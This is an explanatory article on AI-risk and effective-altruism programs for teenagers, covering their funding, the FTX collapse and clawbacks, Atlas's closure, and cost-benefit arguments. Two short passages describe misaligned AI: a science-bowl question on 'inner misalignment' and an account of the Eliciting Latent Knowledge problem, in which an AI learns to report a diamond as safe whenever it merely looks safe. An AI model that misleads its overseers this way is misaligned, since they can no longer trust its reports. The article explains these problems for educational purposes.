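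Early in 2024 he offered three online courses, partly to find out whether teenagers preferred a course built on a school subject or one built on a global problem. *The Mathematics of Morality* attracted five times as many applications as *Dilemmas and Dangers in AI* and ten times as many as the history course. There were 1,563 applicants, which works out to roughly 1,200 for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history. A former student's TikTok video about Leaf had 100,000 views and may have helped one course more than the others. Still, the history course drew the fewest applications, so a school subject was not enough by itself to make a course popular.

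Mathematics also offers a natural introduction to existential risk through expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives has an expected value of 20 lives, so by this measure it is better than saving 10 people for certain. Expected value also makes tiny changes in the risk of extinction look important. With 8 billion people alive, lowering that risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Philosophers disagree about whether such calculations are a good guide when the probabilities are very small and uncertain, which makes them a good topic for a seminar.

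The AI course dealt with existential risk more directly. Leaf advertised it to British schools as *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, promising small tutorials, talks by people working on existential risks from AI, and up to £1,000 for projects afterward. Leaf also promised help with university applications and Oxford and Cambridge interviews, which must have appealed to many students with no particular interest in AI.

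Leaf did not feature effective altruism prominently in its advertising. Leaf (2023) said that the main pages for two of that year's programs did not discuss the movement, but the "About" page and FAQ did.

### Leaf's courses today

Leaf now offers four courses, each taking about five hours a week for five weeks. One covers mathematics and ethics, another AI, and a third biology. The fourth was the history course until the winter of 2026. By that summer, Leaf (2026) was advertising *Policy, Power, and Progress* instead, which covers philosophy, economics and law as well as history. The students, aged 15 to 19, read, do projects, and discuss the material in live seminars led by students from Oxford, Cambridge and Ivy League universities.

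Most applicants don't get a seminar place, but Leaf lets all of them take a course on their own. Leaf says that in 2024 about 250 people finished as fellows, the level with the most support, another 250 as finalists, and 1,200 as independent learners. In the 2026 figures, finalists are the students on the guided course, and everyone else studies independently.

| | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
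| Applicants | 3,901 | 3,580 |
| Accepted for the guided course | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| Certificates for the guided course | 320 | 364 |
| Independent learners who finished | 657 | 470 |
| Tuition paid by parents | $45,000 | $59,000 |

Leaf's completion rate was probably about the same in winter and summer. Of the students Leaf accepted, 73% of about 437 completed the winter program and 75% of about 483 completed the summer one. Leaf reported rates of 87% and 76%, but the winter rate is a share of the students who enrolled, while the summer rate appears to be a share of those accepted.

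The independent track reaches more people, but a smaller share of them finish. Roughly 3,460 winter applicants did not get a guided place, and the 657 who finished alone were about 19% of that number. In summer the figure was about 15%. Leaf had already turned these students down for the seminars, though, and they had no tutor expecting them each week.

Leaf at first asked parents for donations instead of charging tuition. Parents gave £5,600 in early 2024, and Harris expected that such contributions could eventually cover 10–40% of the courses' cost. Leaf later adopted a sliding scale, under which most families pay about $200.

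Leaf and Non-Trivial now recruit for each other. Students from Leaf's winter courses could move directly into Non-Trivial's spring program in 2026. Both application forms also invite people to subscribe to newsletters from six organizations, including 80,000 Hours, and this led to more than 15,000 subscriptions during the year. The three 2026 intakes together received about 11,300 applications, so the forms put many teenagers who were never admitted to a course in touch with such organizations.

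Leaf and Non-Trivial plan to reach 1,600 students in the 2026–27 school year, about twice the 809 who finished a guided Leaf course or a Non-Trivial fellowship in 2026. Most of that growth is more likely to come from Leaf, whose guided completions have risen by more than a third since 2024, while Non-Trivial's numbers have stayed level.

### Debaters and quiz teams

Two smaller projects approached teenagers through competitions they already took part in. One was the Apollo Fellowship, a summer camp for debaters. Open Philanthropy supported it with four grants totaling about $322,000, which Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship* dates to July 2022. The camp covered effective altruism in general, so existential risk may have taken up only part of the time. That summer Open Philanthropy also paid for scholarships at an established debate camp, where the winners could research anything from global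 poverty to existential risk. Debaters already spend weeks learning to defend both sides of a question, so a camp could have them argue against effective altruism as well as for it.

The Prometheus Science Bowl was a buzzer quiz on mathematics and science for school teams. It added a category on existential risk, with the stated aim of introducing talented students to the subject. A quarter of the questions in that category were to be about AI, a quarter about biological threats, and the rest about nuclear weapons, climate change, other dangers, and the use of statistics to judge uncertain claims.

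Entry was free, and the prizes were large for a school quiz. According to Prometheus Science Bowl's *Olympus*, 48 teams competed for $25,000 at the national final in April 2023, and the top 32 won between $250 and $5,000 each. Open Philanthropy gave the project $97,500 in all.

The questions were less about existential risk than the category's name suggests. In one round of that final, published as Prometheus Science Bowl's *Double Elimination 3*, eight of the 48 questions were in the new category. One asked how an AI with "inner misalignment" behaves. The answer was that it does not maximize the reward it was trained on, because it has learned some other goal. Another concerned a disputed experiment with bird flu. But others tested ordinary computer science, asking for the names of standard methods of sorting data or the algorithm behind Deep Blue, the chess computer.

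Prometheus also had a much more demanding contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, an open problem in AI alignment. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that its owners check through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The owners see nothing wrong, although the AI's internal calculations may register the theft. The problem is how to train the AI to report what those calculations contain. If the owners reward answers that seem right to them, the AI may learn to say that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe.

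The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran its own contest on this problem. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, if several people sent in similar ideas, the organizers could publish the idea with a counterexample, a case in which it would fail. Later entries had to deal with every published counterexample. Professional researchers had not solved the problem, so a teenager who entered was likely to learn mostly from finding out why a promising idea didn't work.

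Prometheus Science Bowl paid for its 2023–24 season with leftover grant money and a private donation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It has since stopped holding tournaments, and its organizers have not decided whether to resume.

Essay contests are a cheaper way to reach the same age group. Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest* describes a grant of $76,382 for a 2024 contest on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. High-school students and young people in other age groups could win cash prizes. Entrants had to read and respond to an entire book on the subject, which neither Leaf nor Non-Trivial requires.

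## Who paid, and what became of the programs

Between March 2022 and April 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded about $8.8 million to Atlas and $3.5 million to Non-Trivial. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund announced another $6 million for the two programs, but the fund collapsed that November. Atlas closed a year later. Non-Trivial lost Open Philanthropy's support in 2025 and found a new funder.

### The grants

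| Date | Program | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $5,000,000 | Summer program and scholarships |
| 2022 | Atlas | Future Fund | $5,000,000 announced | Summer program and scholarships |
| 2022 | Non-Trivial | Future Fund | $1,000,000 listed | Unclear |
| July 2022 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | £766,380 plus $64,800 (about $1,005,000) | General support |
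| December 2022 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $1,800,000 | General support |
| April 2023 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $2,000,000 | General support |
| May 2023 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | $315,894 | Online fellowship |
| October 2023 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | £1,019,088 (about $1,264,691) | Online fellowship |
| April 2025 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | $916,374 | Exit grant |

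Open Philanthropy sent its first grant to Atlas through the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, while Atlas was just setting up its own charity. The grant was just enough to cover the large scholarships, but Atlas also had to pay for staff, housing and flights. It spent $8.1 million in 2022, so it could not have kept all its promises on this grant alone. Critics later alleged a conflict of interest over the grant.

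The next two grants were for general support, which an organization can spend as it thinks best. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy described Atlas as doing "applied research" on large talent searches and scholarship programs. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was paying partly to find out whether such a program could work on a much larger scale.

Open Philanthropy also seems to have changed how it described its purpose. Good Ventures lists the April 2023 grant under Open Philanthropy's work to grow "the EA community". Open Philanthropy's own page lists the same grant under its work to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. That wording, which doesn't mention effective altruism, is probably the later one.

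### The collapse of FTX

In early November 2022 many of FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money at once, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Prosecutors accused Sam Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

The Future Fund's staff announced on the day of the bankruptcy that they had resigned and would probably be unable to honor their commitments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. Some recipients had planned whole programs around the money. The MIT Media Lab (2022) had announced a fellowship for graduate students that would pay their tuition, a stipend and $25,000 a year in research costs. It canceled the fellowship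 five days after the bankruptcy, ten months before the first students were due to arrive.

Atlas was in a better position because it had finished its first summer in August and had a second funder, Open Philanthropy, which granted it $1.8 million the month after the collapse and another $2 million in April. These grants totaled $3.8 million, compared with the $10 million that the two funders had announced for the first year. The shortfall is the most likely reason Atlas cut its main scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000.

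Non-Trivial had less to lose. Open Philanthropy had already awarded it about $1 million in July, enough to run an online program with $500 payments for a long time. Non-Trivial opened its first fellowship in December, as planned.

### What happened to the FTX money

The Future Fund's announcements are not evidence that it paid. According to the EA Forum's entry on Atlas, the program had "received" $5 million from the fund by July 2022. Court papers suggest a smaller sum, but they cover only one route the money could have taken.

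The papers exist because bankruptcy law often lets the people managing a bankrupt company's remaining assets, known as its estate, demand the return of gifts the company made while it was insolvent. The company got nothing in exchange for those gifts, and the money should have gone to its creditors, who in this case were mostly FTX's customers. A charity may have to repay such a gift even if it knew nothing of the fraud.

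Much of the Future Fund's money for effective altruist projects had gone through Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that included the Centre for Effective Altruism. In November 2023, FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement under which the American charity would pay more than $22.5 million (Cameron 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The next month, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had together paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the same amount they had received from FTX in 2022.

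The link to Atlas comes from a discussion that Habryka started by pointing out the American settlement in *Habryka's quick takes*. A commenter who had read the court papers listed the projects FTX had given the money for. Most of it was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, but $2.5 million was for Atlas. So half of the announced $5 million apparently reached Effective Ventures, which repaid an equal amount to the estate.

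This comes from one reader's summary, but the totals in the discussion fit the other evidence. Britain's charity regulator put the British charity's repayment at about $4.2 million. Adding the American charity's $22.5 million gives almost exactly the figure Effective Ventures announced.

Atlas does not seem to have suffered from the repayment. An unsigned reply in the same discussion said Atlas would have no budget shortfall as a result. Effective Ventures said it had paid the estate only with money that came from FTX or that another donor had agreed to put toward the repayment. Effective Ventures may still have been holding Atlas's $2.5 million when FTX collapsed, or a donor may have replaced money that Atlas had already spent.

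It is unclear whether the Future Fund ever paid the other $2.5 million. Atlas reported contributions of $13.2 million from 2022 to 2024, according to Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax filings. That is $4.4 million more than Open Philanthropy's three grants. The Future Fund could have supplied some of the difference, directly or through another charity, but so could donors with no connection to FTX.

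The donors' own filings do not settle it. Grantable, which compiles them, lists four organizations that gave to Atlas:

- Factor Philanthropy gave $4.1 million.
- National Philanthropic Trust gave nearly $4 million, including $3.8 million in one year. This is exactly the sum of Open Philanthropy's second and third grants, so it was probably Open Philanthropy's money.
- The American half of Effective Ventures gave $3 million. Since Open Philanthropy had sent its first grant the same way, this could be its money, the Future Fund's or a mixture.
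- Vanguard Charitable gave $180,000.

Organizations like these often pass on money for other people, and Grantable does not identify who was behind Factor's grants, the largest of all.

Even less is known about Non-Trivial. There appears to be no public information on how much of the listed $1 million the Future Fund paid or whether Non-Trivial returned any of it. The commenter's list covered only the American settlement, but Non-Trivial had received most of its Open Philanthropy money in pounds and might have received any FTX money through a British charity.

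If Non-Trivial did receive some of the money, the estate may never have tried to recover it. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and its lawyers pursued the largest first. They concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post about a court-appointed examiner's findings, the estate had by then collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. Effective Ventures' repayment would be more than a third of that.

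The estate had until November 2024 to file claims against the rest. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that a letter demanding repayment did not extend the deadline. After that date, a recipient was probably safe unless the estate had already filed a claim against it or it had signed an agreement extending the deadline.

### Atlas's closing letter

After Atlas had run for two summers, its co-founder Jonas Vollmer wrote to fellows, parents and supporters that there would be no more summer programs. In the letter, Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), he gave three reasons: funders were unlikely to pay for the growth he wanted, the program had achieved less than he had hoped, and he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

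The first reason Vollmer gave was that the "funding landscape" had changed and was unlikely to support the hundreds of students a year he had hoped to take. He did not mention FTX or say that Open Philanthropy had refused to pay for another summer of the same size.

Atlas's cost per student helps explain why growth would have been hard to fund. In 2023 it spent $4.46 million and 88 students attended, or about $50,600 per student. At that rate, 300 students would have cost about $15 million a year, four times the total of Open Philanthropy's last two grants. The cost per student might have fallen as the program grew, since some expenses, such as rent, do not rise with every extra student, but it would have had to fall a long way to make growth affordable.

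The program was still expensive after it cut its scholarship by $40,000. Spending per student fell by roughly $22,000, from about $73,000 in 2022 to about $51,000 in 2023. About $1 million of the 2023 spending went to grants of all kinds. The other $3.4 million, or $39,000 per student, went to staff, buildings, travel and other expenses. SPARC, which relies mostly on volunteers, runs a camp of about the same length for at most $5,000 per student.

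At the end of 2023, Atlas had about $800,000 after subtracting its debts. That was enough for roughly two months at that year's rate of spending, so it would have needed new money soon even without growing. It depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, whose last two grants were worth 85% of what Atlas spent in 2023.

Open Philanthropy was still funding programs for teenagers in late 2023. It awarded Non-Trivial about $1.26 million that October, a month before Vollmer's letter. Non-Trivial had 161 graduates that year, nearly twice as many students as Atlas had, and cost far less per student.

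The second reason is harder to assess. Vollmer wrote that Atlas had succeeded in helping exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects aimed at large problems, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He did not say what he had hoped for. He mentioned a thorough evaluation of the program's effects but gave none of its results in the letter.

His view had apparently changed during the year. When the Atlas Fellowship announced its second competition that spring, it reported that the first summer had been "a fairly transformative experience" for about 30% of fellows. Perhaps the second summer went less well, or perhaps a few more months showed that students can return to school after a transformative summer and do much the same as before. The 30% figure may also have always been below his hopes, given what each place cost.

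Vollmer's third reason was rapid advances in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and by late 2023 many people who worried about AI expected very powerful systems much sooner than they had two years earlier. That expectation weakens the case for training teenagers, because a fellow who was 16 in 2023 would normally finish a first degree in about 2029. If the most important decisions about AI come before then, the fellow probably can't affect them, while an adult already working on the problem can. Vollmer did not spell out this argument, but it is the most natural reading of what he wrote.

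The third reason explains why particular people would leave, but others could in principle have taken over. Vollmer did not mention any attempt to find successors. A successor would have had to raise several million dollars for a program that its own founder thought had fallen short, so the first two reasons probably made the third decisive. Vollmer listed funding first but did not say how much each reason mattered.

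### What Atlas still owed

After closing its programs, Atlas still owed large sums it had promised to students, who were slow to collect them.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $8.43 million | $4.45 million | $0.30 million |
| Total spending | $8.11 million | $4.46 million | $0.83 million |
| Debts at the end of the year | $4.64 million | $3.16 million | $1.64 million |
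| Left after debts | $0.35 million | $0.80 million | $0.54 million |

Atlas counted each scholarship as spending in the year it made the award, even if the fellow collected the money much later. It therefore reported spending $8.1 million in 2022 but still owed $4.6 million that December. Its payments to fellows in 2024 reduced what it owed in grants by about $1.5 million but do not appear as spending for that year.

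At the end of 2024, Atlas had $2.18 million, nearly all of it in cash, and owed about three-quarters of that, $1.64 million, in grants. It will probably have to pay slightly more than $1.64 million, because it recorded scholarships at their net present value, which is lower than the amounts it will eventually pay. The remaining $538,000 should easily cover the difference.

Atlas also requires fellows to provide receipts for their spending within 30 days of getting the money, and it can ask for the money back if they don't. This is stricter than the lump-sum option it advertised in 2022.

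In 2024 it spent $580,000 on premises, 70% of its total spending for the year, although it was no longer running any programs. It also received $261,000 in rent, so it was probably committed to a lease and subletting the space. It sold other assets, most likely equipment, for $99,000, about $45,000 less than their book value. Pay and benefits fell from $734,000 in 2023 to $44,000 in 2024.

Its only new grant that year was $10,000 to a Swiss nonprofit for work on the safe advancement of science and technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx were still its unpaid officers, and Von Arx signed the filing in May 2025.

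### How Non-Trivial and Leaf survived

Non-Trivial depended on Open Philanthropy as heavily as Atlas had. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded it $916,374 as an exit grant, a final payment that gives an organization time to adjust to losing a funder. If the previous grant had covered the 18 months since October 2023, Non-Trivial was spending about $70,000 of Open Philanthropy's money a month. At that rate the exit grant would last 13 months, long enough to run the summer fellowship and look for another funder.

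Open Philanthropy does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving. Two events in 2024 may have contributed, though this is a guess. Non-Trivial had hoped to grow to 700 fellows a year but shrank to 132. It also changed its rules so that a project on dengue fever counted for as much as one on AI, although Open Philanthropy supported the program as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. The exit grant was nearly three times the size of the May 2023 grant, which suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted the program to continue under someone else.

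Leaf was in a worse position with a far smaller budget. Before its summer 2025 courses, it appealed for £70,000 (about $90,000 at the time) to keep going for another 6 to 12 months. Without new funding, its managing director, Jonah Boucher, might have had to look for another job. Leaf had approached several funders and secured nothing, and one had turned it down without giving a reason. It had enough left from its last grant, from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement, to teach one more group of students. If it closed, Leaf promised to return or donate any remaining money to the fund.

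In the appeal, Leaf also said it hoped to cut its cost per fellow by about half, mainly by making discussion groups larger and spending less on their leaders. It was also considering sponsorship, in which other organizations would help pay for the courses and Leaf would direct suitable applicants to those organizations. The newsletters now on its application form may have come from this idea.

One reader of the appeal thought it needed more data, such as the cost per participant and early signs of the courses' effects. Leaf had offered to send its 35-page report to people who asked privately. This was a weak way to raise money from strangers, who had to decide whether to give before they could see the main evidence.

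Non-Trivial and Leaf survived by combining. Non-Trivial moved under Leaf's charity, which is now responsible for both programs. They kept their names and separate courses but recruit for each other.

The combined operation's main funder is now Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic fund that mostly supports advanced mathematics education for young people. It has committed to several years of funding, though the amount does not appear to be public. Open Philanthropy had supported Non-Trivial through a series of separate grants, so the longer commitment should make it easier to hire staff and plan courses, which Non-Trivial had struggled to do in 2024.

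Carina's interest in mathematics also suits both programs, since Leaf has a popular mathematics course and Non-Trivial uses a puzzle test. A funder could value what both programs do for mathematically gifted teenagers even if it cared less than Open Philanthropy did about how many later worked on existential risk.

Parents are the other source of income. They paid Leaf $104,000 in tuition in 2026, more than the total it had sought from donors about a year earlier. That would cover the $70,000 that Non-Trivial offered in project grants, scholarships and special prizes that year. But in late 2023 Non-Trivial had budgeted about $1 million a year for its fellowship, so unless its costs have fallen sharply, tuition pays for only a small part of the combined operation.

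## The case for spending heavily on a few exceptional teenagers

A SPARC alumnus put the full cost of each Atlas fellow at $80,000 to $90,000. If that is right, the $104,000 that parents paid Leaf in 2026 would have covered little more than one fellow. Atlas does not seem to have published a calculation to justify spending that much. Its founders gave parts of the argument in their announcements, and fellows and other readers of the EA Forum supplied much of the rest, mostly in a long dispute there in early 2023.

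### Plenty of money, too few people

When the founders announced the Atlas Fellowship, they wrote that "the world is full of problems that are bottlenecked on talent," meaning that a lack of able people was holding back work on them.

Open Philanthropy, their largest funder, agreed. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire Zabel (2022), who led the team, wrote that it now tried to save committed people's time even when that meant spending more money. A career adviser can talk to only so many people in a week, but a scholarship can make a career more attractive with little staff time. Zabel granted that scholarships usually achieve less per dollar, but they can still be the better choice for a funder that has plenty of money and is short of skilled people's time.

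Zabel also acknowledged that organizations in the movement had many more applicants than jobs. But they competed hard for the most promising applicants, so they lacked a particular kind of person. A weaker point in the argument is that it depends on plentiful money. Zabel wrote in March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed.

### Why a few people might matter most

One commenter thought the impact of people's careers might be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people do most of the total good, much as a few books account for most sales. In that case, attracting one student at the 99th percentile of potential could be worth more than attracting ten at the 95th, and could justify spending an extra $45,000.

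Whether this is true depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose contributions follow a Pareto distribution, a standard simple model of a heavy tail, and the top 20% of people account for 80% of the total. A person's contribution is then proportional to p^(−0.86), where p is the share of people who rank higher. Someone at the 99th percentile (p = 0.01) contributes four times as much as someone at the 95th (p = 0.05), so the ten students would be the better choice. But someone in the top 0.1% contributes at least 29 times as much as someone at the 95th percentile. On these assumptions, the argument works for a program that can find one student in 1,000, but not for one that can only find one in 100.

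A small group of people wins a disproportionate share of science prizes. In a working paper for the Global Talent Fund, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang found that medalists at the International Science Olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, go on to win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. But prizes exaggerate how concentrated scientific contributions are, because a committee may honor two or three people for a discovery that depended on hundreds.

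### Recognizing ability by 17

A heavy tail helps a funder only if someone can tell in advance who is likely to be in it. At least one of the signs Atlas looked for, an olympiad medal, is informative. Agarwal and colleagues found that medalists win the top prizes at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities.

Other research seems to contradict this. Güllich, Barth and colleagues concluded in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025) that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are "largely two discrete populations". Their review covered more than 34,000 top performers in sports, chess, classical music and academia, according to Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?*. In several of its examples, about 90% of the top young performers and the top adults were different people.

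The two findings are compatible. If medalists win 10% of the top prizes, a funder who backs only medalists will miss most future prizewinners but still choose far better than chance. Even so, there are so few top prizes that almost no medalists ever win one. A funder also can't tell from a student's talent for science whether they will want to work on pandemics or AI.

Shlegeris (2020) defended such programs in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, which Zabel later cited, but conceded that ability is probably harder to judge in high school than in college and that gifted students are more spread out at that age. Shlegeris proposed recruiting where these students already gather, as SPARC and ESPR did through olympiads.

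Evidence also suggests that able teenagers need more than recognition. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compared equally talented participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad from different countries. Those from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. Weaker universities or visa problems may contribute to the gap as well as a lack of money, so the finding does not show that a cash award would close it. It does suggest that support would make the most difference in poorer countries. Yet Atlas offered its fellows in India less than a quarter of the main award.

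### Time lost to school and admissions

Atlas's founders complained that much of the world's talent was "stuck in high school spending their free time rowing to get into Harvard". Economists call this kind of activity signaling. Rowing shows an admissions officer that a student is disciplined, but it may teach the student little that helps with a large problem. A student with money and a group of serious friends might feel freer to spend those hours on research or programming.

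Atlas did not remove the pressure, however. Its award was itself prestigious and required a long application, and it paid tutors to help fellows get into the same universities. This may have been realistic, since a degree from a strong university is useful in many careers and good coaching could make applying less work.

Shlegeris worried that students who took the complaint too seriously might stop putting up with the tedious parts of school and get worse grades. Some people who join the movement also give up intellectual hobbies, such as mathematics for fun, because they feel they should be studying AI safety. Shlegeris feared that people who did this very young would become worse thinkers. Free time is valuable partly because it lets students follow interests that have no obvious use.

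### Influence at the start of a career

One commenter described programs like Atlas as "talent arbitrage", which means buying something cheaply because it will soon be worth much more. An 18-year-old earns very little but may earn a six-figure salary five years later. If earning power roughly indicates how much good someone could do, $50,000 is a low price for redirecting a whole career.

Shlegeris gave several reasons why this might be easier with teenagers. They have more free time than adults, and fewer people compete for their attention. They can choose a degree with a problem in mind, and they have longer to develop good habits of reasoning. At a workshop Shlegeris ran for fairly new longtermists, about two-thirds of participants said they had heard of effective altruism before they were 18. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had also favored early contact.

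Broader surveys of the movement are less encouraging. Rethink Priorities found that the median respondent in 2020 had first become involved at 24. According to *EA Survey 2020*, people who joined at about 20 were the most engaged. An analysis of the previous year's data found that people who had joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who had joined at 22 or 23. Starting at 17 therefore seems to do little harm, but these figures show no sign that it produces unusual commitment.

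Early contact does look more common among the people Open Philanthropy surveyed, 27% of whom had encountered effective altruism or related ideas, such as those of the rationality community, by 18. Only about 15% of people in the 2019 EA Survey had heard of effective altruism before 20. Part of the difference comes from Open Philanthropy's broader question, since respondents might have met the related ideas years before hearing of effective altruism.

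Peter Hurford, replying to Shlegeris, pointed out that a student recruited in high school has four years of college in which to lose interest. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours doubted that teenagers would gain as much as adults from the movement's advice. He thought that some causes an adult could choose were more than 100 times better than others by that person's own values, and that few people knew this. Advice for teenagers, such as taking quantitative subjects to keep their options open, was in his view already widely available. Another reader answered that many members of the movement had studied something of little use to their later work and wished they had heard of the movement sooner. Todd agreed that four more years to think about which problem to work on could be valuable.

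Shlegeris also estimated how much value is lost by waiting. If good work loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, recruiting a first-year high-school student is worth 66% (0.9^4) as much as recruiting a first-year college student, because the work starts four years later. Shlegeris thought lower costs could make up for this, since the younger student might be 35% cheaper to recruit. That is plausible for a camp like SPARC, but Atlas was expensive. Even for a fellow one year from college, Atlas at $85,000 would be better value only if a comparable college student cost more than about $94,000 to recruit.

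### What the $50,000 was for

Several people defended the scholarship because it gave winners more freedom to choose what to do. A researcher with no connection to Atlas recalled selling corporate software and teaching mathematics to cover living expenses during early research, and thought $50,000 would have made that unnecessary. A fellow whose parents planned to give no support after high school expected to owe about $150,000 after attending a top university, even with the award. This fellow wrote that the money let many winners take gap years, work on projects for a few months without worrying about rent, and avoid taking corporate jobs to repay their debts.

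Richer students could benefit too. Another fellow could afford college without help but had considered spending a gap year at a company abroad, possibly unpaid. The fellow's parents would probably not have paid for that, and most large scholarships cover only tuition.

Critics answered that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the movement, already paid living expenses for people doing early research. The researcher eventually received one of its grants, but only after settling on a fairly clear direction, and could not have written a good application while still exploring. Another reader added that the fund was slow and that people can act sooner if they already have the money. This defense only partly fits the Atlas rules, because fellows had to wait until they were 18 and were not supposed to spend the money on whatever they liked. One skeptic asked why Atlas restricted the spending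 if the aim was freedom.

The researcher compared Atlas with the Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel created to pay young people $100,000 to skip or leave college and build something. Some Thiel fellows have had remarkable careers. The researcher argued that Atlas could be well worth its cost if a similar group achieved as much for the world as those fellows had in business.

A skeptic doubted that a new program with an unusual purpose could attract applicants as strong as Thiel's in its first year. Someone who had met Atlas fellows replied that those fellows were extremely capable, but admitted that they were not a random sample. Even if Atlas fellows were as able as Thiel's, their successes should take longer to appear and be harder to trace to the award. Thiel wanted people who were ready to start a project and live independently, whereas Atlas chose younger students, many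 of whom would spend the next several years at college.

The money was also supposed to attract students who would not apply for a free camp alone. One commenter compared them to high-frequency traders, whose employers pay them well because they have other good offers, whether or not they need the money. On this view, students with rich parents should be offered more, because a small award would not tempt them. This conflicts with the argument from freedom, because the students to whom $50,000 would make the most difference would often have applied for much less.

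SPARC and ESPR had attracted gifted students for years without such awards. One critic thought a large sum might put off the most committed people, or at least fail to select for them. Atlas could use its essays and interviews to reject applicants who cared only about the money, but not to learn who would have applied for less. When it cut the scholarship to $10,000 in 2023, it could check whether the number or quality of applicants fell, but it does not appear to have published the comparison.

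### How many careers would repay the cost

Suppose the program costs $85,000 per fellow, and a funder would pay at most $1 million for one additional career in a field such as AI safety. The program breaks even if 8.5% of fellows enter such a career because of it, which is nine or ten of the 111 fellows in 2022. For other figures, the break-even share is the cost per fellow divided by the most the funder would pay for one additional career.

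| Assumed value of one additional career | Share who must change course | Number out of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 28.3% | 31 or 32 |
| $1 million | 8.5% | 9 or 10 |
| $5 million | 1.7% | About 2 |

All three values are assumptions, but they can be compared with what else the money could buy. A fellow who had worked for Atlas as a junior counselor estimated that $10 million could save about 2,000 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. That is $5,000 a life, so a career worth $1 million would have to do as much good as saving 200 people from malaria. The fellow expected the first group to save more than 2,000 lives, but admitted that there was no hard evidence for this. The fellow also estimated that there were under 500 full-time AI alignment researchers, in which case ten more would enlarge the field by more than 2%.

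Readers who replied to Shlegeris made guesses about the older camps that fell on both sides of these thresholds. One thought fewer than 1% of participants had gone on to work full-time in effective altruism, which would be too few even if each career were valued at $5 million. Another, who had looked at similar programs, was excited about the careers of about one participant in three. That would be enough at $300,000 a career, but only if the programs had caused nearly all of those careers, and the reader did not know how many they had caused.

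A defender of Atlas thought it worth testing whether the scholarships could produce more than $500 million of value, or about $4.5 million for each of the 111 fellows. Either almost every fellow would have to enter a career worth about $5 million, or one or two would have to achieve something extraordinary. The second is much more plausible, but it makes the program a gamble. Suppose one additional career in 100 is worth $100 million and the rest are worth nothing. Ten additional careers would then have an expected value of $10 million, but there would be about a 90% chance that all ten were worth nothing. A funder with many such programs can accept those odds more easily than one judging a single summer.

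The calculation includes only careers that the program caused. Given the traits Atlas selected for, some fellows would probably have entered AI safety without it. If half of those who entered the field would have done so anyway, about 19 fellows would have to enter it to produce nine or ten additional careers.

It also ignores the delay before fellows start their careers. A 17-year-old fellow in 2022 would normally finish a first degree in about 2027. At Shlegeris's discount of 10% a year, a five-year delay reduces the value of a $1 million career to about $590,000 and raises the break-even number to 16. If half of the entrants would have entered anyway, the funder would need 32 entrants, or 29% of the group, to break even.

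This estimate also leaves out some benefits. It doesn't count a fellow starting a useful company or becoming a better scientist in another field, although such results were closer to Atlas's stated aims than career changes were. It also excludes the value of the scholarships to fellows who do not change course.

Harm is harder to include in the calculation. Shlegeris thought that contact with the rationality community could leave some young people isolated, and that thinking about the risk from AI could disorient them. The calculation assigns zero value to a student who changes nothing afterward, whether they enjoyed the summer or had a bad experience. Subtracting a few thousand dollars for each bad experience would barely change a total in which one career is worth $1 million, so a funder has to consider the students' welfare separately.

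## The case for smaller awards to many more students

These break-even figures assume a fixed cost per fellow. If a smaller award would have attracted the same students, Atlas could have repaid its cost with far fewer changed careers. An alumnus of SPARC made this argument on the EA Forum in February 2023. Atlas had rejected the alumnus, who had many friends among its fellows. The alumnus first asked what the $50,000 bought, since SPARC and ESPR managed without it, and then criticized Atlas for its oversight and for favoring privileged students.

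### The alumnus's estimate

The alumnus added up what Atlas had offered students in its first year:

$50,000 × 100 fellows + $12,000 × 20 fellows in India + $1,000 × 500 finalists + $1 million for projects = $6.74 million

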